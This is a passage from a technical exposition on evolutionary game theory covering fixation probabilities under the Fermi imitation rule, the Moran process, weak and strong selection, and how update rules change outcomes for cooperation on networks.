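In the prisoner's dilemma u is zero and 2v is −21, so a cooperator always earns 21 less than a defector. At β = 0.01 this gap hardly affects a single revision. When the number of cooperators changes, it rises with probability 0.448 and falls with probability 0.552, so the odds of a rise are 0.81 to 1. But to take over, ten cooperators have to gain ten more before they lose ten. The odds of that are 0.81 to the tenth power, or 0.12, which is a probability of 0.11. At β = 0.1 the odds of a rise at each change are 0.12, and the odds of a takeover are below one in a billion. Players still sometimes switch to the worse strategy at this β, since about one change in nine adds a cooperator.

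In the stag hunt the payoff difference is 2j − 22, so cooperators earn less than defectors when there are fewer than eleven cooperators and more when there are more than eleven. The replicator equation puts this tipping point at half the population, or ten. Here it is eleven because players do not play against themselves, which leaves a cooperator with one fewer cooperating partner than a defector has. Starting from eleven cooperators, the two strategies are about equally likely to take over at every β above zero. Starting from five or fifteen, stronger selection makes the more likely outcome even more likely. Plotted against k, φ_k is a straight line at β = 0 and becomes a steep S-curve as β rises. The increases w_i form a bell curve around the tipping point with a standard deviation of 1/√(2βu), which is about seven players at β = 0.01 and about two at β = 0.1. As β grows without limit,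 the curve of φ_k approaches the sudden jump that the replicator equation predicts.

For 5, 11 and 15 cooperators at β = 0.1, the error-function formula gives 0.0036, 0.500 and 0.963, close to the exact values of 0.0034, 0.500 and 0.964.

The snowdrift game behaves differently from the others. The payoff difference is 18 − 2j, so cooperators tend to increase when there are fewer than nine of them and decrease when there are more. If selection is strong enough, the population first drifts towards nine cooperators and stays near that mix for a while before one strategy takes over. The starting point no longer matters by then, so the probability that cooperators take over is nearly the same from 5, 10 and 15 cooperators. Traulsen and colleagues describe this as a plateau, at about 15% for β = 0.05 and about 2% for β = 0.1.

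The plateau falls because the population can leave the mix for good only through a run of chance steps against the payoffs. From nine cooperators, full defection is nine steps away and full cooperation is eleven. Stronger selection makes the two extra steps harder to complete, so the escape is more likely to end in full defection, even though selection is also pulling the population more strongly towards a nearly even mix. This may hardly matter in practice, because the wait for any takeover grows so long with N and β that an observer would see only the mix.

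### Selection against luck in larger populations

As the population grows, luck matters less. Let x be the share of cooperators, and let one unit of time be N revisions. The average change in x per unit of time is p⁺ − p⁻, or

x(1 − x) × (1/(1 + exp[−βΔ]) − 1/(1 + exp[βΔ])) = x(1 − x) tanh(βΔ/2), where Δ = π_C − π_D.

This is the equation that keeps the resting points of the replicator equation. For small β the tanh is nearly equal to βΔ/2, and the replicator equation itself returns, running at β/2 times its usual speed. The population also moves at random around this average, and the size of that movement depends on p⁺ + p⁻. The two copying probabilities add up to 1, so the sum is x(1 − x), without any payoffs in it. The full equation for a large population is

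ẋ = x(1 − x) tanh(βΔ/2) + √(x(1 − x)/N) ξ,

where ξ is random noise with variance one, unrelated to the ξ_k of the takeover formula. Under the Fermi rule, then, selection strength changes the pull on the population but leaves the size of its random movements alone.

In a prisoner's dilemma among twenty players, half of them cooperators, luck typically shifts the share of cooperators by about 11 percentage points in one unit of time. Selection lowers that share at a rate of only 2.6 points per unit of time at β = 0.01, but 20 points at β = 0.1. Over roughly this range of β, the cooperators' chance of taking over falls from modest to negligible.

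Comparisons between populations of different sizes depend on whether payoffs are totals or averages. Traulsen and colleagues add up a player's payoffs from all its games, so at the same β, doubling the population roughly doubles the payoff gaps. Traulsen and Hauert, like Altrock and Traulsen, use the average payoff per game. With twenty players, the totals are nineteen times the averages, so β = 0.01 for totals is the same as β = 0.19 for averages. In a population of 10,000 with average payoffs and β = 0.19, the pull is still about 2.4 points per unit of time, but luck moves an evenly split population by only half a point.

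For average payoffs, Traulsen and Hauert use the product of population size N and selection strength β to separate the cases where selection or chance dominates. When Nβ is much larger than 1, a rare strategy that earns less has almost no chance of taking over, as in the replicator equation. When Nβ is much smaller than 1, which strategy takes over is mostly luck. Payoffs can therefore decide the outcome in a large population even if they only weakly affect each individual.

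### One cooperator against one defector

The takeover probabilities above depend on the starting mix, so a fairer comparison starts each strategy with a single individual. Let φ_C be the probability that a single cooperator takes over a population of defectors, and φ_D the probability that a single defector takes over a population of cooperators.

The single cooperator succeeds with probability φ_1, which is 1/(w_0 + … + w_{N−1}). A single defector succeeds when N − 1 cooperators fail, and the probability of that is the last of the N increases, w_{N−1} divided by the same sum. The sum cancels, so

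φ_C/φ_D = 1/w_{N−1} = exp[β(N − 1)(uN + 2v)].

β multiplies the exponent but cannot change its sign. If uN + 2v is positive, a lone cooperator has the better chance at every β above zero, and if it is negative a lone defector does. The expression uN + 2v also has a plain meaning. It is the payoff difference 2uj + 2v at j = N/2, so the strategy with the better single-mutant chance is whichever one earns more when the population is split half and half. The halfway point matters because the logarithm of the ratio adds up the payoff differences at every mix from 1 to N − 1 cooperators, and the average of a straight line over that range is its value in the middle.

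| Game (N = 20) | Cooperators' advantage at ten each | φ_C/φ_D | At β = 0.01 | At β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | −21 | exp(−399β) | 0.018 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Stag hunt | −2 | exp(−38β) | 0.68 | 0.022 |
| Snowdrift | −2 | exp(−38β) | 0.68 | 0.022 |

Defectors have the advantage in all three games. At β = 0.1, a lone cooperator in the stag hunt takes over with probability 0.000003 and a lone defector with probability 0.00013. In the snowdrift game, the probabilities are 0.019 and 0.84. The ratio between the two probabilities is the same in both games, although a lone mutant of either type is far less likely to take over in the stag hunt. Without selection, each probability would be 0.05. Stronger selection therefore increases the defectors' advantage as a ratio, but in the stag hunt it also makes takeovers by either strategy rarer.

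The defectors' win in these two games is a narrow one. In terms of the payoffs,

uN + 2v = (N/2)(R + S − T − P) − (R − P).

In both games R + S equals T + P, so the first part is zero and only the second term, −(R − P) = −2, remains. This term arises because players do not play against themselves. Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008) show in *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates* that if players also collected a payoff from playing themselves, the term would disappear and the two strategies would tie in both games. In large populations the first part usually outweighs the second, and the comparison reduces to whether R + S exceeds T + P, the condition for risk dominance.

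Population size can therefore change which strategy is ahead, while selection strength cannot. Antal and colleagues give the example of a snowdrift game with payoffs R = 10, S = 3, T = 11 and P = 1. Defectors are ahead in populations of up to 17, the strategies tie at 18, and cooperators are ahead from 19 upwards. In a prisoner's dilemma, cooperators are not ahead at any population size, because T exceeds R and P exceeds S, which makes the first part of the expression negative too.

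### What the ratio means when mutations are rare

The ratio becomes a statement about the long run once players occasionally mutate. Suppose that mutations are so rare that one mutant either takes over or dies out before the next appears. The population then spends nearly all its time in one uniform state or the other, and the only question is how long it spends in each. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, prove that the takeover probabilities of single mutants are enough to answer it. If both kinds of mutation are equally common, the share of time in full cooperation is

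φ_C/(φ_C + φ_D) = 1/(1 + exp[−β(N − 1)(uN + 2v)]).

This is the Fermi function applied to the population instead of a player. The payoff difference at an even split replaces the difference between two players, and the factor N − 1 makes the curve much steeper. In the stag hunt and the snowdrift game, the population cooperates 50% of the time at β = 0, 41% at β = 0.01, 13% at β = 0.05 and 2% at β = 0.1. In the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperates less than 2% of the time even at β = 0.01.

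With two strategies and rare mutation that is equally likely in both directions, stronger selection enlarges the winner's advantage but never changes the winner. It can change the winner if mutation favours the strategy that selection opposes. Fudenberg and Imhof stress that the relative frequency of different mutations affects the long-run shares even when all of them are very rare, because a single mutant can be enough to convert the population. Suppose that in the stag hunt defectors try cooperating ten times as often as cooperators try defecting. The odds of finding the population in full cooperation are then 10 × exp(−38β). The population cooperates 60% of the time at β = 0.05 but only 18% at β = 0.1, and defection becomes the more common state above about β = 0.06.

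Such a bias is plausible when mutations stand for mistakes or experiments, since some mistakes are easier to make than others. Fudenberg and Imhof use the Moran process to analyze a game with three strategies and ten players. With equal mutation rates, the population spends 6% of its time on the second strategy. When players of that strategy make mistakes a hundred times less often, that share rises to 87%.

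### How rare is rare?

*How small are small mutation rates?* (2012) gives bounds on the mutation rate for this approximation. In most games a rate below 1/(N ln N) is enough, which for twenty players is about one revision in sixty. Games in which the strategies coexist, such as the snowdrift game, need a rate below exp(−N)/√N, or about one in two billion for twenty players, because the population must leave the mixed state before the next mutation and takes extremely long to do so.

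For comparison, *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) puts the mutation rate at a single site in human DNA at around one in a hundred million per generation, about twenty times higher than that bound. It also notes that rare mutation is hard to interpret in models of learning, because it depends on how often people reconsider their strategies. People also experiment a good deal, so the 2% above is nearly meaningless as a forecast for a snowdrift game played by people.

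Selection strength affects the strategies' percentages more than it affects which one wins. Antal and colleagues prove that the strategy that earns more at an even split is more common on average at any mutation rate and any selection strength, as long as mutation favours neither side. The proof uses symmetry. If uN + 2v is zero, the payoff difference with j cooperators is the opposite of the difference with N − j. A rise from j cooperators is then as probable as a fall from N − j, so over time the population has j cooperators as often as it has j defectors, and the two strategies are equally common on average. Raising R or S from that point makes every rise more likely and every fall less likely, so cooperators become more common than defectors on average. Raising T or P has the opposite effect.

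The size of the winner's lead depends heavily on mutation. In the snowdrift game with β = 0.1, if one revision in a hundred ignores payoffs and picks a strategy at random, the exact solution gives an average of 44% cooperators, compared with 2% when mutations are vanishingly rare. Defectors are ahead in both cases, but at the higher rate the population hovers around nine cooperators because new mutants keep arriving before it can become all cooperators or all defectors.

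The proof requires payoffs that add up over games and an update rule that depends only on payoff differences. The Fermi rule satisfies both requirements, while the standard Moran process does so only when selection is weak. Foster and colleagues add that results of this kind are limited to identical players in games between pairs.

### More players or more strategies

In games with more than two players, the payoff difference need not be linear in j, and the even split loses its special role. Under the Fermi rule, the same strategy still wins at every β when mutations are rare. The rule's odds are exactly exponential, so φ_C/φ_D equals the exponential of β times the sum of all the payoff differences, and the sign of that sum, which decides the winner, does not depend on β. *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* (Wu, García and colleagues, 2013) shows that this result depends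 on the exact formula, using a game with three players and two strategies. The same strategy is ahead at every selection strength under the Fermi function, but the lead changes as selection gets stronger under a rescaled error function with almost the same shape. The paper also reports that in two-player games the same strategy stays ahead at every selection strength, whatever the imitation function.

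With three strategies, the ranking can change with β even in two-player games under the Fermi rule. The long-run shares depend on six takeover probabilities instead of one ratio, and these probabilities change at different speeds as β rises. Wu and colleagues drew random payoffs for three-strategy games and found that in about a quarter of them, at least two strategies swapped ranks at some β. Swaps became more frequent with more strategies, until they were almost certain. They also prove that in some games all three strategies are equally common at β = 0 and again as β grows without limit, but change ranks in between, so checking only the two extremes can miss swaps.

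In one of their examples, groups play a public goods game in which some members contribute, some contribute nothing (defectors), and some contribute and also pay to fine the defectors (punishers). Under the Moran process with rare mutations, punishers are the most common type when selection is weak, but defectors are the most common when it is moderate. A researcher who studied only weak selection would conclude that punishment wins. Similarly, in the four-strategy model of *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (2025), which uses the Fermi rule, costless communication sustains cooperation in a well-mixed population only if selection is weak.

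## Do update rules agree when selection is weak?

In a well-mixed population with two strategies, most update rules give a lone mutant nearly the same chance of taking over when selection is weak, provided β is rescaled for each rule. On a network, the rules give different results no matter how weak selection is, and the choice of rule can determine whether cooperation spreads.

Biologists often assume weak selection because any one game is only one of many influences on an organism's success. It also makes the mathematics much easier because straight lines can approximate the curves.

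### From the curve to a line

Let Δ be the model's payoff minus the focal player's. Near Δ = 0 the Fermi function is almost straight:

1/(1 + exp[−βΔ]) ≈ 1/2 + βΔ/4.

The next term in the series is −(βΔ)³/48, so the linear approximation 1/2 + βΔ/4 is accurate when βΔ is small but quickly becomes inaccurate as βΔ grows. At βΔ = 0.1, the approximate and exact values both round to 0.525. At βΔ = 1 the approximation gives 0.75 instead of 0.731, and at βΔ = 2 it gives 1 instead of 0.881.

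For two strategies, the replicator equation already emerged from the tanh equation at small β. The line gives it for any number of strategies. In a large well-mixed population, players of strategy j switch to strategy i at the rate x_i x_j[1/2 + β(π_i − π_j)/4], and players of i switch to j at the rate x_i x_j[1/2 − β(π_i − π_j)/4]. The halves cancel, so strategy i gains x_i x_j β(π_i − π_j)/2 from strategy j. Adding up over all j gives

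ẋ_i = (β/2) x_i(π_i − π̄),

where π̄ is the average payoff in the population. This is the replicator equation, again at β/2 times its usual speed. Any other smooth imitation rule whose curve slopes upwards at zero gives the same equation at a different speed.

The linear approximation can be accurate for a single revision and still fail for a takeover. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma among twenty players, it gives a copying probability of 0.4475 at β = 0.01, close to the exact value of 0.4477. But Altrock and Traulsen's first-order formula for takeovers gives ten cooperators in this game a probability of −0.025, which is impossible, while the exact value is 0.11. Selection acts on every step of a takeover, so the formula is accurate only when Nβ is well below 1, where β multiplies average payoffs. In this game β multiplies payoffs summed over 19 opponents, so 0.01 is equivalent to 0.19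 on average payoffs, and Nβ is 3.8.

### The Moran process

In the Moran process, which Patrick Moran introduced in 1958, players reproduce in proportion to their fitness and their copies replace random players, without anyone comparing payoffs. In the version for games, a player's fitness is 1 + βπ, where 1 is a baseline that everybody shares, π is the player's payoff, and β sets how much the payoff adds to fitness.

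Suppose there are j cooperators with fitness f_C and N − j defectors with fitness f_D. The number of cooperators rises if a cooperator reproduces and a defector dies:

p⁺ = jf_C/[jf_C + (N − j)f_D] × (N − j)/N.

It falls if a defector reproduces and a cooperator dies:

p⁻ = (N − j)f_D/[jf_C + (N − j)f_D] × j/N.

Dividing one by the other leaves

p⁻/p⁺ = f_D/f_C = (1 + βπ_D)/(1 + βπ_C) ≈ 1 − β(π_C − π_D).

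Under the Fermi rule the same ratio is exp[−β(π_C − π_D)], which is also about 1 − β(π_C − π_D) when β is small. The probability of a takeover depends only on this ratio, so to first order the two processes give the same probability from any starting mix.

### The one-third rule

When does selection help a lone cooperator? If payoffs did not matter, it would take over with probability 1/N, so the natural test is whether φ_1 exceeds 1/N. With j cooperators, a cooperator earns Δ_j = 2uj + 2v more than a defector, in the notation used for takeovers above. The exact formula is φ_1 = 1/(w_0 + … + w_{N−1}), and for small β each w_i is about 1 − β(Δ_1 + … + Δ_i). In the sum of all the w's, Δ_1 therefore appears N − 1 times, Δ_2 appears N − 2 times, and Δ_j appears N − j times. This gives

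φ_1 ≈ 1/N + (β/N²) × [(N − 1)Δ_1 + (N − 2)Δ_2 + … + Δ_{N−1}].

The bracket is a weighted sum of the payoff differences Δ_j, with the most weight on mixes with few cooperators. A population that starts with one cooperator and changes by random drift also spends most of its steps in those mixes. Because Δ_j is linear in j, the sum has the same sign as Δ at the weighted average of j, which is (N + 1)/3. Selection therefore helps a lone cooperator if cooperators would earn more than defectors when they make up about one third of the population.

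In a stag hunt, cooperators earn more than defectors once their share of the population exceeds the tipping point x*. In a large population, weak selection favors a lone cooperator taking over if x* < 1/3, or equivalently if R + 2S > T + 2P. This is the one-third rule. With R = 6, S = 1, T = 5 and P = 2, x* is 1/2, so selection works against a lone cooperator. It also works against a lone defector, because defectors earn more only once they exceed half the population.

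Raising R from 6 to 8 moves the tipping point to 1/4, and cooperators then pass the test in any population of more than fourteen. But the rule holds only while selection is weak. With twenty players and payoffs added up over all games, the exact formula gives a lone cooperator these chances:

| β | Chance that a lone cooperator takes over |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 |
| 0.002 | 0.051 |
| 0.01 | 0.043 |
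| 0.05 | 0.005 |

Cooperators earn less than defectors until there are seven of them. Random drift often takes the population past that point when selection is weak, but seldom when it is stronger. A lone cooperator is still more likely to take over the population than a lone defector at every β, because cooperators earn more at an even split. "Selection favours cooperation" can be true or false of the same game at the same β, depending on whether a lone cooperator's chance of taking over is compared with a lone defector's or with its own chance under random drift alone.

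### How far does the agreement go?

Wu, Altrock and colleagues (2010), in *Universality of weak selection*, asked how many terms of the expansion different rules share. They considered every pairwise rule in which a player copies with probability g(βΔ), where g is smooth, never decreases, and is positive at zero. To first order, φ_1 depends on the rule only through 2g′(0)/g(0), which is 1 for the Fermi rule. A rule with a value of 2 gives the same first-order result as the Fermi rule with twice the selection strength.

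The agreement extends to second order, where φ_1 depends on the square of the same number. The ratio p⁻/p⁺ is g(−βΔ)/g(βΔ), which becomes its reciprocal when Δ changes sign, so its logarithm has no Δ² term. Two pairwise rules that match at first order therefore also match at second order, and differences appear only at third order.

Szabó and Hauert once used the function 1/(1 + exp[−βΔ + α]), in which a positive α makes players reluctant to switch. Such players change strategy less often, but payoffs have more influence on the direction of the changes they do make. As α grows from 0, 2g′(0)/g(0) rises from 1 towards 2, so selection affects takeovers among very reluctant players as if it were twice as strong.

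Moran processes share only the first-order term with the Fermi rule. Their second-order term depends on the curvature of the function that turns payoff into fitness, and on the payoffs themselves as well as their differences. Suppose β = 0.1, a cooperator earns 1 and a defector earns 2. With fitness 1 + βπ, the ratio p⁻/p⁺ is 1.2/1.1, or 1.09. If everybody's payoff rises by 10, it becomes 2.2/2.1, or 1.05. Under the Fermi rule it is 1.11 in both cases. With this fitness function, the first-order formula is accurate for a Moran process only if β times the payoffs is well below 1, whereas the Fermi rule only requires β times the difference between payoffs to be small.

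The Moran process avoids the problem if fitness is exp(βπ). Then f_D/f_C is exactly exp[−β(π_C − π_D)], and Wu and colleagues point out that the takeover probabilities equal those of the Fermi rule at any β. Only exponential fitness functions can match a pairwise rule in every game, because the rule uses only the payoff difference, and f_D/f_C depends on that difference alone only when fitness is exponential. Fitness-based and comparison-based models are therefore interchangeable under weak selection, but usually not under stronger selection.

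Takeover times agree less well than takeover probabilities. A neutral mutant that takes over needs 2N(N − 1) revisions on average under the Fermi rule and half as many steps in the Moran process. Altrock and Traulsen showed that the first-order effect of selection on this time depends on the payoffs only through R − S − T + P in both processes. The size of the effect varies with N in slightly different ways. When N = 20, the effect as a fraction of the neutral time is 15% larger under the Fermi rule than in the Moran process. At second order, no rescaling of β makes two pairwise rules match in general, because the curvature of g at zero also matters.

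The time a successful mutant needs to take over depends on R − S − T + P, which is −1 in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1. Under weak selection, a lone defector that takes over therefore needs slightly longer than a neutral mutant would, even though defectors always earn more. A constant advantage would not change this time to first order, but the defectors' advantage shrinks as they spread, so the population stays mixed for longer.

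These results don't cover some rules. With g = 1/(1 + exp[−(βΔ)³]), the curve is flat at zero, so the first- and second-order terms in β vanish and the one-third rule fails in general. Under the replicator rule, a player never copies someone who earned less, so g(0) is zero. Every change in a well-mixed population then favors the strategy that earns more, however small β is, so weak selection has no meaning. The results also apply only to games with two strategies. Wu and colleagues mention work on three-strategy games in which the Fermi rule can differ considerably from the Moran process even under weak selection.

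### Four rules on a network

In a well-mixed population it makes no difference whether the Moran process starts with the birth or the death. On a network it makes a great deal of difference. Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, compared four rules on very large random networks in which every player has the same number of neighbours, z, with z above 2:

- **Pairwise comparison** is the Fermi rule with a random neighbour as the model.
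- **Birth–death**: a player reproduces with probability proportional to its fitness, and the copy replaces a random neighbour.
- **Death–birth**: a random player dies, and its neighbours compete for the empty place in proportion to their fitness. Read as learning, a player drops its strategy and copies a neighbour without considering its own payoff.
- **Imitation updating**: a random player either keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour, and its own fitness counts alongside theirs.

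When selection is weak, players copy their neighbours almost at random. This quickly produces clusters of players with the same strategy, while the overall share x of cooperators hardly changes. A cooperator's neighbour then cooperates with probability [(z − 2)x + 1]/(z − 1), which is more than x. Ohtsuki and Nowak calculated how x slowly changes given this clustering, using an approximation that tracks only pairs of neighbours. They obtained the ordinary replicator equation for a modified game, which adds a correction H to S and subtracts it from T, leaving R and P unchanged.

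| Rule | Correction H | When cooperators win in the donation game |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | (R + S − T − P)/(z − 2) | Never |
| Birth–death | (R + S − T − P)/(z − 2) | Never |
| Death–birth | [(z + 1)(R − P) + S − T]/[(z + 1)(z − 2)] | b/c > z |
| Imitation updating | [(z + 3)(R − P) + 3(S − T)]/[(z + 3)(z − 2)] | b/c > z + 2 |

Some published versions of these formulas contain errors. The review by Roca and colleagues swaps the labels of the death–birth and imitation corrections. McAvoy and Hauert (2015), in *Asymmetric Evolutionary Games*, swap the death–birth and birth–death corrections in their final formulas, although the preceding steps lead to the correct ones. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* uses the same death–birth term as Ohtsuki and Nowak.

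With R = 1 and P = 0, the correction H under pairwise comparison is (S − T + 1)/(z − 2). In the donation game, where R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0, the benefit b cancels and H is −2c/(z − 2). A defector's advantage is c in a well-mixed population and cz/(z − 2) on the network, so it doubles with four neighbours. Under death–birth, H is positive when b is large enough, and it outweighs the cost c exactly when b/c exceeds z. Ohtsuki and Nowak note that the death–birth and imitation conditions match those that Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues had found by studying takeover probabilities in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*.

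The rule matters just as much in other games. With four neighbours each, the corrections lead to these predictions for the three example games:

| Game (R, S, T, P) | Well-mixed | Pairwise comparison or birth–death | Death–birth | Imitation updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (3, 0, 5, 1) | All defect | All defect | All defect | All defect |
| Stag hunt (6, 1, 5, 2) | Tipping point at 50% | Tipping point at 50% | All cooperate | All cooperate |
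| Snowdrift (3, 1, 5, 0) | 33% cooperate | 17% cooperate | 70% cooperate | 55% cooperate |

In the snowdrift game, the same network halves cooperation under one update rule and doubles it under another. Lowering the selection strength β makes the population evolve more slowly but doesn't bring these predictions closer together. They converge only as the number of neighbours z grows, because every correction then shrinks towards zero.

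Roca and colleagues point out that, with R = 1 and P = 0, each of these corrections depends on the game only through S − T, so a stag hunt and a snowdrift game with the same S − T receive the same correction. In simulations with strong selection, however, networks usually affect the two games differently, often in opposite directions. The result that the Fermi rule never favors cooperation in the donation game also applies only to weak selection, since cooperators can survive on a lattice under this rule at moderate noise.

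### Who competes with whom

The thresholds for the donation game depend on whose payoff a cooperator has to beat. If each player on a network has four neighbours and half the players cooperate, the formula for clusters gives a probability of 2/3 that a cooperator's neighbour also cooperates. A cooperator therefore has 2.67 cooperating neighbours on average.

Under pairwise comparison, the cooperator competes with those neighbours, the same players it helps. They too have 2.67 cooperating neighbours on average, because each has at least this one cooperator next to it. Both sides therefore receive 2.67b, so the benefit gives the cooperator no advantage, however large b is. The cooperator loses 4c over its four games, while a neighbour, who cooperates only two times in three, loses 2.67c on average, which leaves the cooperator 1.33c behind.

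Under death–birth updating, a neighbour of the cooperator dies, and all the players around the empty site compete to fill it. The cooperator's rivals are therefore two steps away from it, whereas under pairwise comparison they are its immediate neighbours. On average, the candidates, including the cooperator, have 2.33 cooperating neighbours and pay 2.67c. The cooperator receives 0.33b more than this average and pays 1.33c more, so it does better than average if b > 4c, which is the condition b/c > z for z = 4. Wang, Perc and Szolnoki (2024), in *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs*, show that this account also holds for any number of strategies and for games with more than two players.

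Imitation updating is a mixture of the two, because the player who revises also counts its own fitness. In *Inertia in spatial public goods games under weak selection*, Wang and Szolnoki (2023) calculated that first neighbours count for 2/(z + 2) of the comparison and second neighbours for z/(z + 2), where z is the number of neighbours each player has. With four neighbours, only two thirds of the 0.33b advantage remains, and the threshold rises from 4 to 6.

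Wang and Szolnoki let players overvalue their own success by multiplying a revising player's fitness by exp(τ), where τ measures inertia. In the donation game on a very large network, this makes the threshold for cooperation z + 2exp(τ). A strongly negative τ gives the death–birth condition, τ = 0 gives imitation updating, and as τ grows the threshold rises without limit, as under pairwise comparison. In their public goods game, each player on a square lattice belongs to five groups of five, and each group's contributions are multiplied by r before its members share them equally. On a very large lattice, cooperation spreads only if r exceeds 3.57 in the death–birth limit, 3.95 at τ = 0 and 5 in the limit of large τ. At r = 5, players get back exactly what they contribute, so in the limit of large τ cooperation spreads only when there is no longer a dilemma.

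### Uneven networks and changing games

In real networks, people have different numbers of neighbours. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) derives the weak-selection condition under death–birth updating for any network and any two-strategy game, including games that change from round to round. On a star, where one hub connects to everybody else, no benefit is large enough for cooperation to spread in the donation game. On a wheel, which adds a ring of links around the hub, cooperation can spread if there are more than eight players and the benefit is large enough. When all N players are neighbours of one another, the threshold for the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c is −(N − 1). This negative threshold means that selection favours spite, in which players reduce their own payoff to harm others.

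Mixing in a second game can remove these obstacles. If the players on a star sometimes play the snowdrift game instead of the donation game, the threshold becomes finite. When all players are neighbours, the donation game must make up less than (2N − 4)/(2N − 1) of the rounds, which is 92% for twenty players.

Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which letting the game change helped cooperation even under birth–death and pairwise comparison. Mutual cooperation could move two players to a more valuable game. A cooperator then receives more from a cooperating neighbour than a defector would, so the benefit no longer cancels when cooperator and defector compare payoffs.

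McAvoy and Hauert tested a related prediction, which gives some idea of how weak selection must be for these network results to hold. They let costs and benefits differ from place to place, and proved that under weak selection the population behaves as if every place had the average payoffs. They simulated the snowdrift game under death–birth updating on random networks of 500 players with three neighbours each. At β = 0.01, the results agreed with the prediction apart from small deviations. At β = 0.1 they departed from the theory, and at β = 0.5 the population no longer behaved as if every place had the average payoffs.

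## What happens to imitation when selection is very strong?

Selection in nature is sometimes strong. *Intriguing effects of selection intensity on the evolution of prosocial behaviors* (2021) gives the example of the peppered moth in England. Once industrial soot had darkened the moths' surroundings, dark moths were better hidden from predators than light ones, so they spread. When selection is strong among imitators, people rarely copy someone who is doing worse than they are.

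### Certain direction, random timing

In the limit of large β, players copy only those who earned more. In a mixed population where defectors always earn more, the number of cooperators can then only fall. It falls by one whenever chance picks a cooperator as the focal player and a defector as the model, which has probability

p⁻ = j(N − j)/N²

when j of the N players cooperate. Such a meeting may come at once or only after many revisions, so the timing stays random. Traulsen and colleagues call this limit "semi-deterministic".

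The average wait for the next change is N²/[j(N − j)] revisions. With twenty players, that is 21 revisions when there is a single defector and four when half the players defect. Adding up the waits from one defector to twenty gives

2N × [1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N − 1)],

or 142 revisions, with a standard deviation of 38. The size of the payoff gap does not appear in this formula. It also drops out of the equation for a large population, because the hyperbolic tangent approaches 1 or −1 and leaves ẋ = x(1 − x) when cooperators earn more and ẋ = −x(1 − x) when they earn less.

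The standard Moran process has no such limit. Altrock and Traulsen (2009), in *Deterministic evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations*, write its fitness as 1 − β + βπ, a weighted average of a baseline of 1 and the payoff π. β cannot exceed 1, where fitness equals payoff, and the maximum is lower if some payoffs are negative. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 1, 4 and 2, and ten cooperators among twenty players, a cooperator earns a total of 37 and a defector 58. Even at β = 1, defectors reproduce only 58/37 times as often as cooperators, so 39% of changes still add a cooperator. Writing fitness as 1 + βπ, as in the comparison of rules above, lets β grow without bound, but the ratio of defector to cooperator fitness still only approaches 58/37.

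Exponential fitness, exp(βπ), removes this ceiling. In the limit of strong selection, a defector always reproduces, but its copy replaces a random player, who may already be a defector, so the takeover time is again random. A lone defector among twenty players takes over in 71 steps on average, half as many as under the Fermi rule. Altrock and Traulsen designed a process in which players with low payoffs are also more likely to die. In its limit, the highest earner replaces the lowest earner at every step, and the lone defector takes over in exactly 19 steps.

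### How long a takeover takes

A neutral takeover takes 2N(N − 1) revisions, which is 760 for twenty players and about two million for a thousand. In the strong-selection limit, a lone defector takes over in 142 revisions for twenty players and about 15,000 for a thousand. In their paper on fixation times, Altrock and Traulsen cite Tibor Antal and István Scheuring's result that takeover times under selection grow roughly as N ln N in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, and exponentially in the snowdrift game.

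The exact formulas show that the time until all players use the same strategy differs greatly between games, even in a population of twenty. The table gives this time as the average number of revisions, starting from ten cooperators. The payoffs are the ones used above for takeover probabilities, summed over all opponents.

| Game | β = 0 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 | Limit of large β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
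| Prisoner's dilemma | 535 | 137 | 91 | 75 | 73 |
| Stag hunt | 535 | 203 | 134 | 95 | 73 |
| Snowdrift | 535 | 4,500 | 83,000 | 65 million | Never |

The stag hunt takes longer than the prisoner's dilemma because ten cooperators is just below the tipping point of eleven, where the two strategies earn almost the same. Further from the tipping point, selection is stronger and the population changes quickly. A lone cooperator in a stag hunt seldom takes over when β is large, but Altrock and Traulsen found that when it does, it needs less time than a neutral mutant. Cooperators who stay rare for long usually die out, so those that take over must pass the tipping point quickly.

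In a prisoner's dilemma, the average time for a population to become uniform again after a lone defector appears can first rise and then fall as β grows. At β = 0 it is 142 revisions, mostly because defection usually disappears early. In the limit of large β it is also 142, but defection always takes over. At intermediate β the average is higher because defection survives more often than at β = 0 and spreads more slowly than in the limit.

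In the snowdrift game, selection causes the delay because it keeps returning the population towards nine cooperators. To get from there to full defection, the number of cooperators has to fall through eight, seven and so on down to one. Cooperators earn more than defectors at each of these steps, by 2 at eight cooperators, 4 at seven, and so on up to 16 at one. These differences add up to 72, and the main factor in the waiting time is exp(72β). This is why Traulsen and Hauert say the waiting time grows exponentially with both selection strength and population size.

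How fast the waiting time grows with N depends on whether β multiplies average or total payoffs. With average payoffs, the exponent grows roughly in proportion to N. At β = 1.9, which for twenty players is the same as 0.1 on total payoffs, doubling the population to forty multiplies the main factor by about 13,000. With total payoffs, the exponent grows roughly with N², so the waiting time rises even faster.

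If each of the twenty players reconsiders once a day on average, then at β = 0.1 the prisoner's dilemma ends in less than a week, while the snowdrift game lasts about eleven years. At β = 0.2, the snowdrift game lasts about 9,000 years. At β = 0.1, the snowdrift population has a 98% chance of ending in full defection, but before then it has between five and thirteen cooperators more than nine tenths of the time, so the likely ending is almost no guide to what an observer would see.

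The waiting times also vary widely around these averages. They follow a roughly exponential distribution, because a population that has stayed near nine cooperators for years is no closer to leaving than one that has just arrived there. About one population in ten becomes uniform within a tenth of the average time.

At any finite β, one strategy is certain to take over the snowdrift population eventually, but in the limit of infinite β neither ever does. With nine cooperators, the two strategies earn the same, so the population moves to eight or ten cooperators with equal probability, and from there it can only move back to nine. The replicator equation, which predicts a stable mix, is therefore a better guide to strong selection than the takeover probabilities.

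### Copying the better earner is not best response

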